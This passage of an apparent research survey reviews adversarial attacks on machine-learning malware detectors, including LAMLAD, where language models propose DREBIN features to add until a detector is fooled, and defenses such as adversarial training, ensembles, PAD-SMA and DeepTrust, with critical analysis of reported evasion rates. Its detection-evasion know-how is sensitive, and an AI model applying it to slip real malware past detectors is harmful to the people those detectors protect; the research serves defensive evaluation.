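In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025) replaced the trained generator with a general-purpose language model. Their attack, LAMLAD, only adds DREBIN features. It can undo its latest addition and try another, but it never removes a feature of the original malware.

One language model proposes one feature to add at a time. A second model classifies the app from its whole feature list, without information about what changed, and explains its classification. The first model uses that explanation to make its next proposal. The loop ends when the second model classifies the app as benign or after ten attempts. The second model serves the same purpose as MalGAN's substitute detector, but it never receives the target detector's outputs. It can work without them because the language models,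 when given access to Android documentation, detected malware about as well as the target detectors did.

The team trained three detectors on 80% of a collection of 20,000 malicious and 20,000 benign apps. They tested four pairings of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, models from 2024 and early 2025. The evasion rates include only malware that the detector caught before the attack.

| Detector | Detection before attack | False-positive rate | Evasion rate, by pairing | Reduction after retraining |
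|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 97.2% | 3.3% | 88.8–97.1% | 31.4 on average |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97.6% | 2.1% | 86.2–96.7% | 40.3–48.0 |
| Neural network | 96.9% | 3.4% | 91.3–97.5% | 32.9 on average |

The pairings needed an average of 2.6 to 4.4 attempts. Each attempt adds at most one more feature, so LAMLAD makes far fewer changes than MalGAN did in Podschwadt and Takabi's tests.

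Lan and Nait-Abdesselam added 50 evasive samples from each pairing to the training data and retrained the detectors. If the reductions are in percentage points, about 62% of the attacks still evaded the support vector machine and the neural network after retraining, and roughly half evaded the trees. That is a large improvement from 200 samples in a training set of about 32,000. The improvement suggests that the language models often choose similar features, though the paper doesn't analyze which ones.

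The team retrained the detectors on a fixed batch, although it calls this adversarial training. LAMLAD doesn't use the target's outputs, so it couldn't adapt to the retrained detectors as MalGAN did. The remaining evasion rates therefore measure the defense against an attacker who doesn't respond to it. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam don't report the retrained detectors' false-positive rates, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging more apps of every kind.

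## Training on mixtures of attacks and on groups of models

A detector trained on one attack often fails against another. While developing their defense for the 2019 challenge at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Li and colleagues trained a network on Android malware altered by a single gradient search. In white-box tests, that search got only 4.9% of the malware past the network, but the Grosse attack got 39.3% past it.

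Researchers have tried two remedies: training on several attacks at once and combining several models. Many studies use both, so it is hard to tell which one helps.

### Keeping the most damaging of several attacks

Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, two of the same researchers, ran several attacks on each malware sample and trained on whichever result had the highest loss. Their objective is

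min over θ of the average over programs of [ L(θ, x, y) + max over h in H of L(θ, h(x), y) ],

where H is the collection of attacks and h(x) is the vector that attack h makes from x. As in the objective of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, the attacks alter only malware, but this one also includes the loss on the unaltered malware.

The maximum covers only a few search results, but it is at least as high as the loss that any one of the attacks finds. Li and Li used four versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves fractional feature values along the gradient and rounds them at the end:

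- The ℓ1 version changes only the feature with the largest gradient at each step.
- The ℓ2 version moves all features in proportion to their gradients.
- The ℓ∞ version moves all features by the same amount, as dFGSM does.
- The Adam version adapts the step size for each feature, using earlier gradients.

Together they take 350 search steps per malware sample in each training step, compared with 50 in the 2018 experiment.

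These attacks can hide some API calls and text strings as well as add features, so they are not addition-only. Li and Li argue that training should allow every change an attacker might make, since a larger set of changes can only raise the worst loss. That is true of an exact search, but an approximate search may do worse with more choices.

Tests of the method used the DREBIN malware and apps from late 2017 in the AndroZoo archive, with 10,000 features for each collection. The table gives evasion rates for 800 malware samples from each collection, counting samples the detector missed even without an attack. The copying attack makes the malware resemble each of 30 benign apps in turn and keeps a version that evades detection. The repeated mixture runs all four PGD attacks, then starts again from the best result, up to five times.

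| Data and attack | No defense | rFGSM training | Adam training | Mixture training | Five networks | Five varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, Grosse | 100% | 41.5% | 36.4% | 8.0% | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| DREBIN, PGD ℓ∞ | 100% | 51.3% | 25.9% | 27.6% | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| DREBIN, copying | 89.4% | 37.9% | 39.3% | 19.6% | 17.0% | 22.3% |
| DREBIN, repeated mixture | 100% | 77.3% | 85.0% | 34.9% | 61.8% | 47.3% |
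| AndroZoo, Grosse | 77.4% | 61.0% | 74.0% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 10.6% |
| AndroZoo, PGD ℓ∞ | 77.4% | 2.3% | 21.8% | 47.6% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| AndroZoo, copying | 100% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 77.1% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| AndroZoo, repeated mixture | 77.4% | 64.0% | 74.3% | 70.3% | 40.4% | 27.3% |

Mixture training helped most against the Grosse attack. But the mixture includes a similar attack, the ℓ1 version of PGD, which could account for the gain by itself. Li and Li didn't test this by training a network on that attack alone. The 2018 Windows results suggest that such training wouldn't be enough to resist other attacks, since the network that Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained on the Grosse attack remained easy to evade with dFGSM.

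Including an attack in the mixture doesn't ensure resistance to it. On AndroZoo, PGD ℓ∞ got 47.6% of malware past the mixture-trained network but only 2.3% past the rFGSM-trained one. Li and Li suggest that training on four attacks leaves a network less prepared for each. The test attacks could also take up to 1,000 steps, compared with at most 100 in training.

The repeated mixture got 70.3% of the AndroZoo malware past the mixture-trained network, not much less than the 77.4% with no defense. Copying got 77.1% past it without using gradients. Li and Li think malware in this collection resembles benign apps more closely. If so, the problem comes partly from the features rather than the training.

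The added resistance also came with more false alarms. On DREBIN, the false-positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.7% with mixture training and to 5.0% with the plain group of five networks.

### When several networks help

Li and Li combine five networks into a group by taking a weighted sum of their scores. In the plain version, all five train together on the mixture of attacks. In the varied version, four of the networks also train on one attack each, and the fifth also trains on unaltered programs.

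They proved that, under their assumptions, the squared error of a group of five networks is at least a fifth of its best member's. The theorem limits how much a group can help but doesn't imply that it will help, and five networks that make the same mistakes are no better than one.

Under the repeated mixture, the plain group had a lower evasion rate than the single network on AndroZoo (40.4% versus 70.3%) but a higher one on DREBIN (61.8% versus 34.9%). Li and Li conclude that a group helps when its members are robust enough. Their conclusion doesn't fit these results well, because the single network was much more robust on DREBIN, where the group did worse.

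Training the networks on different attacks didn't make them disagree more either. Li and Li found that the members' scores on altered DREBIN malware were more correlated in the varied group than in the plain one. The average correlation was 0.56 versus 0.40 under copying, and 0.39 versus 0.18 under a stronger form of the repeated mixture.

An earlier Microsoft study, *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models* (2018), reached a more optimistic conclusion about groups of models. Stokes, Wang and colleagues trained an odd number of networks without adversarial training and combined their votes. They used about 2.4 million Windows files with distinct feature vectors. The 50,000 yes-or-no features came from running each file in an emulator and recording its text strings and API calls. The six attacks removed suspicious features, added benign-looking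 ones or alternated between the two, choosing features by gradient or at random.

Voting resisted these attacks better than distillation or a penalty on large weights did. Stokes and colleagues report that none of the three defenses significantly reduced accuracy. Networks with more hidden layers were also harder to evade, so part of the resistance may depend on each network's design.

A vote helps only if changes that fool one network often don't fool the others. Podschwadt and Takabi's ensemble of three ordinary networks gave no protection against JSMA. Li and Li also note that He, Wei and colleagues broke two ensemble defenses for images in 2017. The Microsoft result is therefore weak evidence that voting would stop an attacker who targets the whole group.

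### The 2019 challenge on sorting malware

The framework by Li and colleagues combines adversarial training, a group of networks and a denoising autoencoder. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the original feature vector from an altered one, which should make the classifier less sensitive to the alterations. The team tested the parts on DREBIN with white-box attacks:

| Attack | Adversarial training | With autoencoder | Five such networks |
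|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | 39.3% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 9.6% | 14.5% | 26.4% |

Each added part made the Grosse attack less effective but PGD ℓ∞ more effective, so the added parts seem to have shifted the vulnerability from one attack to the other without removing it.

The paper's highest figure, an average detection rate of 98.5% across 11 attacks, comes from gray-box tests in which the attacker used a substitute network. Nine of the 11 attacks made malware easier to detect, and even the undefended network caught every randomly changed sample. The white-box average of 89.1% is more informative, although an attacker would choose the most effective attack rather than an average one.

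In the challenge, entrants sorted Windows malware into five classes, such as worms and trojans. The 106,428 features recorded API calls and short sequences of them, but the organizers had replaced the names with numbers. Entrants didn't know which attacks the organizers had used or which changes would keep the malware working. The team therefore trained its networks to withstand small changes to any feature.

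Its group of ten networks won with a score of 73.6%, the harmonic mean of two F1 averages, one for altered samples and one for unaltered samples. A later version with five networks correctly classified 76.0% of the altered samples. Li and colleagues present the gap between this and the 98.5% on DREBIN as evidence that defenders need to know the attack.

The comparison can't establish that, because the challenge was also a harder task. It had five classes instead of two, and in the team's cross-validation an ordinary network had an average F1 of only 85.5% without any attack. The challenge also had no benign programs, so its scores don't measure evasion or false alarms.

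### A second model that flags altered programs

In all these groups, every network has the same task. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a second model that detects signs of alteration. If this model flags an app that the malware detector classifies as benign, the system returns "not sure" and leaves the app for further analysis. Otherwise, the system returns the malware detector's classification.

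An attacker who knows both models has to fool the detector without triggering the flag. The training search therefore maximizes

J(x′) = L(θ, x′, 1) − λψ(x′),

where ψ is the second model's score, which is higher for more suspicious vectors, and λ sets how much that score counts.

The detector's loss can have many separate peaks, and a gradient search may stop at a low one. To prevent this, the team made ψ convex, which means that its surface is shaped like a bowl. Subtracting a large enough multiple of a bowl from a bumpy surface leaves a single hill, and a gradient search can climb that from any starting point. The condition is

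λM > K,

where M is the smallest curvature of ψ and K is the largest curvature of the detector's loss. The second model is a network without negative weights between its layers, though direct connections from the input may have them. The detector uses smooth functions in its hidden units, because a sharp corner would make K infinite.

The inner maximizer is a stepwise mixture of attacks. At each step it tries an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ move, scores each after rounding, and continues from the best. It can therefore switch between kinds of move during an attack, unlike Li and Li's method, which runs each attack to the end before comparing them. The full system is called PAD-SMA.

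### What the guarantee covers

Li and colleagues proved that the search approaches the highest value of J. After T steps on d features,

(remaining gap) / (initial gap) ≤ exp( −(T/d) × (λM − K)/(λN + K) ),

where the gap is the distance in J from the maximum and N is the largest curvature of ψ. The last fraction can't exceed 1. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, the right side is therefore at least e^(−0.01), or about 0.99. This guarantees that the search closes only about 1% of the gap, and guaranteeing 90% would take at least 23,000 steps. The search may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

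A second theorem states that training approaches a point where small changes to the parameters barely affect the worst loss, apart from an error caused by the inexact search. The theorem doesn't limit how high the loss is at that point, so PAD's guarantee is about the training process, and evasive vectors may still exist.

The proofs also treat features as fractions and assume that the curvature condition holds. The team checked the curvature of J on 100 samples from each of two datasets. On Malscan, one of the two, J still curved upward in some directions, so the condition didn't fully hold.

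### What PAD-SMA gained

The team compared PAD-SMA with AT-MaxMA, a single network trained on a mixture of three PGD attacks, following Li and Li's approach. All detectors used the same 10,000 features, which the team chose after removing some that are easy to manipulate. The attacks could again hide some API calls. An attack on PAD-SMA succeeds only if it gets past both of its models, so "not sure" counts as caught.

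| Data and attack | No defense | Second model only | rFGSM training | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, Grosse | 100% | 99.4% | 52.0% | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| DREBIN, repeated mixture | 100% | 100% | 56.6% | 30.4% | 11.3% |
| DREBIN, copying | 90.0% | 90.0% | 33.5% | 29.4% | 25.7% |
| Malscan, Grosse | 100% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 22.7% | 14.7% |
| Malscan, repeated mixture | 100% | 99.1% | 98.4% | 52.9% | 16.5% |
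| Malscan, copying | 93.0% | 93.0% | 60.1% | 47.5% | 46.3% |

The second model was almost useless without adversarial training. PAD-SMA did better than AT-MaxMA, but it has both a second model and a different search. The team didn't test the stepwise mixture on a single network, so the comparison can't separate their effects. On DREBIN, PAD-SMA's training also gave altered malware ten times as much weight as AT-MaxMA's did. This can't explain all of the improvement, because the weights were equal on Malscan, where the improvement against the repeated mixture was even larger.

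Some of the attacks were too weak to provide much evidence. Five were designed to fool both models at once, but none of them got more malware past PAD-SMA than evaded it without an attack. Copying provided more evidence, getting 46.3% of malware past the system on Malscan, while the best gradient attack got 16.5% past. The gradient attacks must therefore have missed evasive vectors for at least 29% of the malware, despite the theory that J has only one peak. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later defeated both AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA with a stronger search.

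PAD-SMA's false-positive rate was 2.4% on DREBIN and 8.6% on Malscan, compared with 0.5% and 2.7% for the undefended network. These rates don't include benign apps marked "not sure". The team set the second model to flag 5% of ordinary apps, though many of the flagged apps were malware.

### DeepTrust and the 2025 Android contest

DeepTrust, which won the feature-space track of the contest run by Sotgiu and colleagues, also combines adversarial training with several models. The contest, often called ELSA-RAMD, is part of an EU research project called ELSA. Entrants ran the organizers' code on their own detectors and submitted the results.

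Under the competition rules described by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, detectors were trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. They could use up to 1,461,078 DREBIN features. The winner was the detector that caught the most malware after 100 changes, with ties broken by the results after 50 changes and then 25.

The attack was a genetic algorithm. It started from lists of features found in benign apps, kept the lists that lowered the malware score most, and combined and randomly altered them to make new ones.

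DeepTrust's training adapts a cheap method that Shafahi and colleagues developed for images. Ordinary adversarial training completes a whole search before each training step, but this method alternates between the two:

1. Train on the current altered version of a batch.
2. Find the permitted features with the largest gradients, up to a limit of k, and change them to raise the loss.
3. If more than k features now differ from the original, undo some changes at random.
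4. Repeat on the same batch until it has been used m times, then carry the changes over to the next batch.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of training steps the same.

The team trained a strong network with m = 10 and k = 100, and a weaker one with m = 2 and k = 75. The strong network's training labels were an even mix of the true labels and a random forest's predictions, which was meant to make it less overconfident. DeepTrust then classifies an app as follows:

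- If the strong network's score is at least 0.78, the app is malware.
- Otherwise, if the weaker network's score is at least 0.5, the app is malware.
- Otherwise, a separate anomaly detector determines whether to accept the weaker network's "benign" answer. If not, the strong network decides, with a threshold of 0.5.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that the last stage forces the attacker to adapt a third time. But that stage uses the same strong network, so lowering both networks' scores below 0.5 is always enough.

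The table gives evasion rates over all test malware. SecSVM is the linear detector with limited weights by Demontis and colleagues.

| Detector | False-positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 1.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% | 66.2% | 80.1% |
| Strong network alone | 1.7% | 19.8% | 53.0% | 73.4% | 87.6% |
| Weaker network alone | 0.4% | 24.5% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 95.7% |
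| SecSVM | 0.4% | 24.6% | 85.0% | 89.4% | 94.6% |
| Original DREBIN detector | 0.4% | 22.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the strong network. At 25 changes, it resisted the attack slightly better alone than as part of DeepTrust, but its false-positive rate was above the contest's 1% limit. The DeepTrust chain brought the rate just below the limit and lowered evasion after 100 changes by 7.5 points. The team doesn't report how the strong network alone would do with a stricter threshold, which would be the fairest comparison.

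In separate tests with simpler networks, the team chained an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. For one pair, chaining lowered the false-positive rate from 1.6% to 1.2% and the evasion rate after 50 changes from 82.4% to 78.9%. This suggests that chaining can help a little, and not simply by flagging more apps.

Part of that help may depend on the attacker following a single score. Suppose the strong network gives an app 0.80 and the weaker one gives it 0.95. DeepTrust reports 0.80. If an added feature lowers the strong network's score to 0.77, DeepTrust switches to the weaker network and reports 0.95. The genetic algorithm would treat this useful change as a setback. An attacker with access to both networks could lower both scores at once, but the contest didn't include such an attack.

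The team also chose its training settings by running the contest's attack on validation data, so the results measure resistance to an attack it had prepared for. Its competition was limited too, because apart from the organizers' two baselines, the other qualifying methods were designed to cope with changes in apps over time or with model updates. DeepTrust's win therefore doesn't show whether it is harder to evade than AT-MaxMA or PAD-SMA.

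In the problem-space track, the attack edited real apps without knowing the features. DeepTrust, which was not an official entry in this track, caught 77.7% of the altered malware, almost as much as without an attack. The same attack reduced the detection rate of the original DREBIN detector, which had no defense, from 77.3% to 3.8%.

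## How budgets and stronger attacks changed the measured robustness

The evasion rate of PAD-SMA, the two-model system from the previous section, depends on the attack and how many features it can change. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked the system without taking its second model into account, 3.32% of the malware evaded detection. When they attacked both models, the rate was 36.34% with at most 10 changed features and 94.56% with no limit. A well-known image attack, converted to yes-or-no features in the usual way, reached only 8.25%, also with no limit.

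These results differ in the attacker's knowledge, the budget and the quality of the search. An evasion rate is hard to interpret without knowing all three, because a weak search can produce the same low rate as a robust detector.

### Choosing a budget

An attacker who alters an image needs to keep the change within a budget, because people would notice a large one. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that the target of a malware attack won't look at the program's binary content, so even a large change leaves the program nearly as useful to the attacker. An attacker can also alter almost any static feature by adding useless sections or system calls to the file.

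Budgets in malware studies are partly arbitrary. Grosse and colleagues' limit of 20 added features only makes sense if the defender looks for apps with too many features. The number of added features is also a rough measure of the attacker's effort, because one piece of transplanted code can add dozens at once.

Tests with small budgets measure how many features an attacker has to add to evade the detector. If the test sets no limit on added features, it measures how often the attack can find any evasive vector. A detector can do well on small budgets and still fail almost completely without a limit.

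### How rounding can hide an evasive vector

Attacks that round fractional feature values at the end, such as dFGSM and rFGSM, can lose an evasive vector they have already found.

Suppose a piece of malware has a score of 2.5 and evades detection if its score falls below 0. It lacks ten benign-looking features, each of which would lower the score by 1, so adding any three is enough. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimizes the sum of squared changes. It would raise all ten features by about 0.26, for a sum of 0.68, because switching on three features would give a sum of 3. The resulting fractional vector scores −0.1 and evades detection.

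Rounding at 0.5 switches all ten features off again. The tester then records a failed attack, although three additions would evade the detector. Random rounding switches each feature on with 26% probability, so it switches on three or more only about half the time.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi avoid this by switching features one at a time, starting with the largest change, which takes three switches in the example. They call the method prioritized binary rounding and say the order partly reflects each feature's importance, but their published algorithm sorts only by the size of the change.

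The table compares evasion rates for this method and the better of the two older ones, fixed and random rounding. The attacks had no limit on changes. AT-rFGSM is a network trained on rFGSM, and AT-MaxMA is a network trained on a mixture of gradient attacks. The σ-zero attack, also from image recognition, tries to change as few features as possible.

| Detector | CW, older rounding | CW, prioritized | σ-zero, older rounding | σ-zero, prioritized |
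|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 49.45% | 100% | 94.88% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 26.10% | 68.36% | 78.64% | 85.95% |
| AT-MaxMA | 37.18% | 65.37% | 81.31% | 92.56% |
| PAD-SMA | 8.25% | 36.82% | 69.91% | 79.64% |

The older rounding methods weaken CW much more because it spreads its changes over many features. The choice of rounding method can also change how the defenses rank. Under CW, AT-rFGSM looks safer than AT-MaxMA with the older methods, but slightly less safe with prioritized rounding.

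### The σ-binary attack

Better rounding can't fully repair an attack that was looking for the wrong kind of change. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi therefore designed a new attack, σ-binary, which looks for the smallest number of changed features. That number jumps from one whole value to the next, so it has no useful gradient. The attack replaces it with a smooth approximation and minimizes

loss(x + δ) + (1/m) × sum over features j of δ_j² / (δ_j² + σ),

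where δ_j is the change to feature j, m is the number of features and σ is a small positive constant. Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for any substantial change. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.26 counts as 0.985. In the example above, ten such changes would count as 9.9 and three whole additions as 3.0, so the attack would prefer the three additions. It also sets very small changes to zero as it goes.

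The loss measures how far the malware is from evading detection:

loss = max(z_1 − z_0, −κ),

where z_1 and z_0 are the detector's scores for malware and benign. The loss stops falling once the benign score leads by the margin κ. If the search always stopped exactly at the boundary, rounding could easily push the result back to the malware side. After the search has settled, the attack therefore varies κ within a small range around zero. A positive margin pushes the vector further into the benign region, while a negative one lets the search retreat and give up changes it may not need.

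If the defense has a second model that flags altered programs, the attack adds a similar term for that model's score. It tries several weights for this term, since the program still gets flagged if the weight is too low, and the search puts too little emphasis on evading the malware detector if it is too high.

The attack takes up to 10,000 steps per sample, compared with 50 in the 2018 Windows experiment. It applies prioritized rounding as it searches and keeps the vector that evades the detector with the fewest changes.

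### Evasion at different budgets

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested eight detectors on Malscan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, half of them malware. The detectors used 10,000 DREBIN features, selected much as in the PAD tests. The attacker had full access to every model.

Four of the defenses (KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN) take a malware detector that was not adversarially trained and add a detector of altered inputs. KDE and DLA look for unusual activity inside the network, DNN+ adds an "outlier" class, and ICNN uses the second model from PAD without adversarial training. In the evasion rates, an app counts as caught if either detector flags it.

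| Defense | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| KDE | 93.07% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DLA | 91.20% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DNN+ | 97.45% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| ICNN | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |

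The median covers only successful attacks. The team reports attacking 3,104 malware samples, but a test set of the stated size, a fifth of the collection, would contain only about 2,300. The margin of error is at most about two percentage points with either number.

The four added detectors provided almost no protection. More than 90% of the malware evaded each of them with at most 10 changes, and all of it did with 20. Adding a detector can also raise more false alarms without making evasion noticeably harder. ICNN flagged 10.6% of benign apps, compared with 3.1% for the undefended network, but malware evaded both at the same rate with 10 changes.

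Adversarial training made evasion harder. The typical successful attack on AT-MaxMA needed 30 changes instead of four, and a third of the malware couldn't evade it with 50 changes. The protection mostly disappeared when the attacker could change any number of features.

The best defense depends on the budget. AT-MaxMA had the lowest evasion rate at 10 and 50 changes, but with no limit on changes, PAD-SMA's rate was two points lower than AT-MaxMA's. PAD-SMA's rate barely rose beyond 50 changes. That may mean little of the remaining malware can evade it, or that the attack's search tends to get stuck on these samples.

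The comparison isn't quite fair, because the detectors had different false-positive rates. AT-MaxMA flagged 9.6% of benign apps and PAD-SMA 10.4%, so part of their advantage over the undefended network may come from labeling more apps as malware overall.

### How much the new attack mattered

Li and colleagues reported that PAD-SMA kept an accuracy of at least 83.45% against 27 attacks on Malscan, except against copying attacks that could imitate 10 or more benign apps. PAD-SMA was also much harder to evade than AT-MaxMA in their tests. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later measured a higher evasion rate and, at small budgets, found AT-MaxMA harder to evade than PAD-SMA.

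The new algorithm accounts for only part of this increase. The table also shows results for older attacks run with many more steps, settings tuned to each defense and, where necessary, prioritized rounding. There was no limit on changes.

| Attack | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 68.36% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| PGD ℓ1 | 79.96% | 32.76% | 69.14% |
| PGD ℓ2 | 89.21% | 91.75% | 79.90% |
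| PGD ℓ∞ | 85.47% | 84.09% | 75.52% |
| σ-zero | 85.95% | 92.56% | 79.64% |
| Copying | 83.92% | 83.09% | 67.20% |
| σ-binary | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

PGD ℓ2 got 79.90% of the malware past PAD-SMA, whereas the best gradient attack in the original tests got only 16.5% past it on the same collection. The two teams may have trained different copies of PAD-SMA, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the original attacks stopped too early or used poor settings. Running an older attack with enough effort exposed most of the weakness, and using σ-binary raised the success rate by another 15 points.

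No single older attack would have given a reliable ranking. Judged by PGD ℓ1 alone, AT-MaxMA would have seemed by far the strongest defense, with an evasion rate of 32.76%, but PGD ℓ2 reached an evasion rate of 91.75% against the same network.

All but one of these attacks targeted the whole defense. The exception ignored PAD-SMA's second model. Every sample it altered fooled the malware detector, but the second model flagged 96.68% of them. DNN+ also did better in this test, with an evasion rate of 61.37%, while KDE, DLA and ICNN still let more than 90% through. PAD-SMA thus protects much better against attackers who don't know how it works, but a defender can't rely on secrecy if attackers can obtain or study the product.

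### Additions, removals or both

The σ-binary attack can remove features as well as add them, so its results don't measure resistance to addition-only attacks. Its rounding step sets a feature to 1 if the attack raised its value and to 0 if the attack lowered it. The attack also keeps each feature within lower and upper limits, which could prevent it from removing certain features, but Jafari and Shameli-Sendi don't list these limits or report how many changes were removals.

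Their setup resembles that of Li and colleagues, who let PGD add and remove features within limits meant to keep the malware working, so the σ-binary attack probably removed some features.

This matters most for AT-rFGSM, because rFGSM in its original form only adds features, and a detector trained on additions may have no resistance to the removal of a suspicious feature. The 99.45% result therefore doesn't show that additions alone can almost always evade such a network. However, earlier addition-only tests on Windows malware, such as those with topk+, do show that rFGSM training leaves detectors highly vulnerable to some attacks.

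AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA already included some feature removals in training, so their high evasion rates are a more direct failure of the defenses. An addition-only test would still show how much of the attacker's success against them depends on removing features.

### Measuring what training added

Bostani and colleagues raised another problem with evasion rates. A detector may resist an attack because of its training, or because the attack would have failed against an ordinary detector too. In a version of their paper revised in November 2025, they present Rubik, a framework for comparing adversarial training across datasets, feature lists, types of model and training settings. Its main measure is

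R_rel = 100 × (R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v).

R_h is the percentage of altered malware that the hardened model detects, and R_v is the same percentage for an ordinary model under the same attack and budget. R_rel is the percentage by which training reduces the evasion rate, and it is negative if training makes evasion easier. If detection rises from 20% to 60%, or from 80% to 90%, R_rel is 50% because training halved the evasion rate in both cases.

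For the Malscan results above, AT-MaxMA has an R_rel of 75% at 10 changes, 35% at 50 and 3% with no limit. The corresponding values for PAD-SMA are 62%, 10% and 5%. R_rel makes different settings easier to compare, but it has to appear alongside the evasion rate, since a 50% reduction could leave 40% or 10% of malware undetected. It also doesn't account for false alarms.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested AdvDA, a detector that adapts as malware changes over time, and found that even without any defense it resisted MalGuise, a black-box attack. Anyone who tested only the adversarially trained version could have mistakenly credited the training for that resistance.

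### Training on one realistic attack

Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, which took over six months. They tested them with two attacks that make realistic edits to Android apps:

- PK-Greedy, a white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, finds the benign features with the most influence and selects feasible edits that add them.
- EvadeDroid, a black-box attack, sees only the detector's answers and has no access to its features or parameters.

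They used these attacks for training too, along with PGD and the saliency-based JSMA. Neither PGD nor JSMA checks that a working app could have the resulting features.

One feature list had 10,000 DREBIN features. The other, RAMDA, has 379, and a typical app has a much larger share of them switched on. The table shows the neural network results on 1,000 malware samples that the detectors caught before the attack. The training and test attacks had the same budget. The team describes the percentages as robustness gained from adversarial training, so they probably exclude attacks that an ordinary network would have resisted anyway.

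| Features | Budget | Trained with | Against PK-Greedy | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 50 | PGD | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| DREBIN | 50 | JSMA | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| DREBIN | 50 | PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| DREBIN | 80 | PGD | 26.4% | 29.6% |
| DREBIN | 80 | JSMA | 36.3% | 50.9% |
| DREBIN | 80 | EvadeDroid | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| RAMDA | 50 | PGD | 47.4% | 59.4% |
| RAMDA | 50 | JSMA | 51.2% | 65.4% |
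| RAMDA | 50 | EvadeDroid | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| RAMDA | 90 | PGD | 45.7% | 57.6% |
| RAMDA | 90 | JSMA | 47.8% | 61.0% |
| RAMDA | 90 | PK-Greedy | 63.2% | 31.0% |

With DREBIN features, training on PK-Greedy worked well against PK-Greedy but did almost nothing against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA worked nearly as well against PK-Greedy and far better against EvadeDroid. Realistic training examples can therefore be too narrow, because they cover the features that one attack tends to change, and the next attacker may use others.

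With RAMDA, by contrast, training on EvadeDroid gave the best protection against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues compared how often each feature changed during training and during the attacks, and found that EvadeDroid's training examples covered many of the features that PK-Greedy later used. They conclude that robustness depends on this overlap.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* concludes from nine defense configurations that adversarial training designed for image attacks doesn't carry over to malware. The DREBIN results don't support such a broad conclusion, because training against JSMA, which also came from image recognition, gave the most balanced protection.

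### Effects of the budget, the model and the feature list

Bostani and colleagues found no consistent trend in the robustness of neural networks for training budgets between 5 and 100 changes, although a larger budget should in theory uncover more weaknesses. With DREBIN features, PGD training budgets from 100 to 800 brought little or no further benefit and sometimes made the detector easier to evade. One possible reason is that an attacker with a small budget can't reach the heavily altered vectors that this training covers.

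Training on stronger evasive examples didn't reliably help either. PGD usually produces examples that the detector misclassifies with high confidence, while JSMA's are closer to the decision boundary. On one of the two app collections, JSMA training did better than PGD training in 120 of 240 comparisons.

With a fixed budget of 50 changes, neural networks often became more robust as the share of malware altered in each training epoch rose from 10% to 100%.

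The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of training attack. With DREBIN features and a budget of 100, a linear detector trained on PGD gained 46.1% robustness against PK-Greedy and 49.0% against EvadeDroid. With JSMA, the best training attack for a neural network on the same features, it gained only 0.4% against each. Bostani and colleagues think a linear boundary needs high-confidence examples to move it far enough. The linear detector also loses much of its clean performance when the boundary moves. At a budget of 70, a decision tree gained more from JSMA than from PGD, but it gained far less against EvadeDroid (17.7%) than against PK-Greedy (46.8%).

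Training was usually more effective with RAMDA's shorter, denser feature list than with DREBIN's. Among neural networks trained with JSMA at 20 different budgets, 17 had an R_rel above 50% against PK-Greedy when using RAMDA features, compared with 12 when using DREBIN features. This fits Podschwadt and Takabi's results with a short list of permissions. But the RAMDA and DREBIN lists also contain different kinds of information, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of length.

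Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A decision tree trained with PGD on RAMDA detected 58.1% of malware altered by PK-Greedy at a budget of 50 changes, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. It is hard to see why five extra changes would cause such a drop and another five would reverse most of it. To save time, Bostani and colleagues recommend fixing the random seeds in large studies instead of repeating each experiment. A fixed seed makes a result reproducible, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed.

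The same trees also provide evidence against treating a smooth decision boundary as a sign of robustness, as some researchers do. The team measured smoothness by checking how often random changes altered a model's answer. The tree's score fell from 0.16 at a budget of 50 to 0.13 at 55, so the boundary became slightly smoother as robustness collapsed.

### What a convincing test would contain

The 2025 Android contest that DeepTrust won comes close to a good design. It tested detectors at several budgets on apps newer than the training data. It also limited false positives, so a detector couldn't look robust just by flagging more apps.

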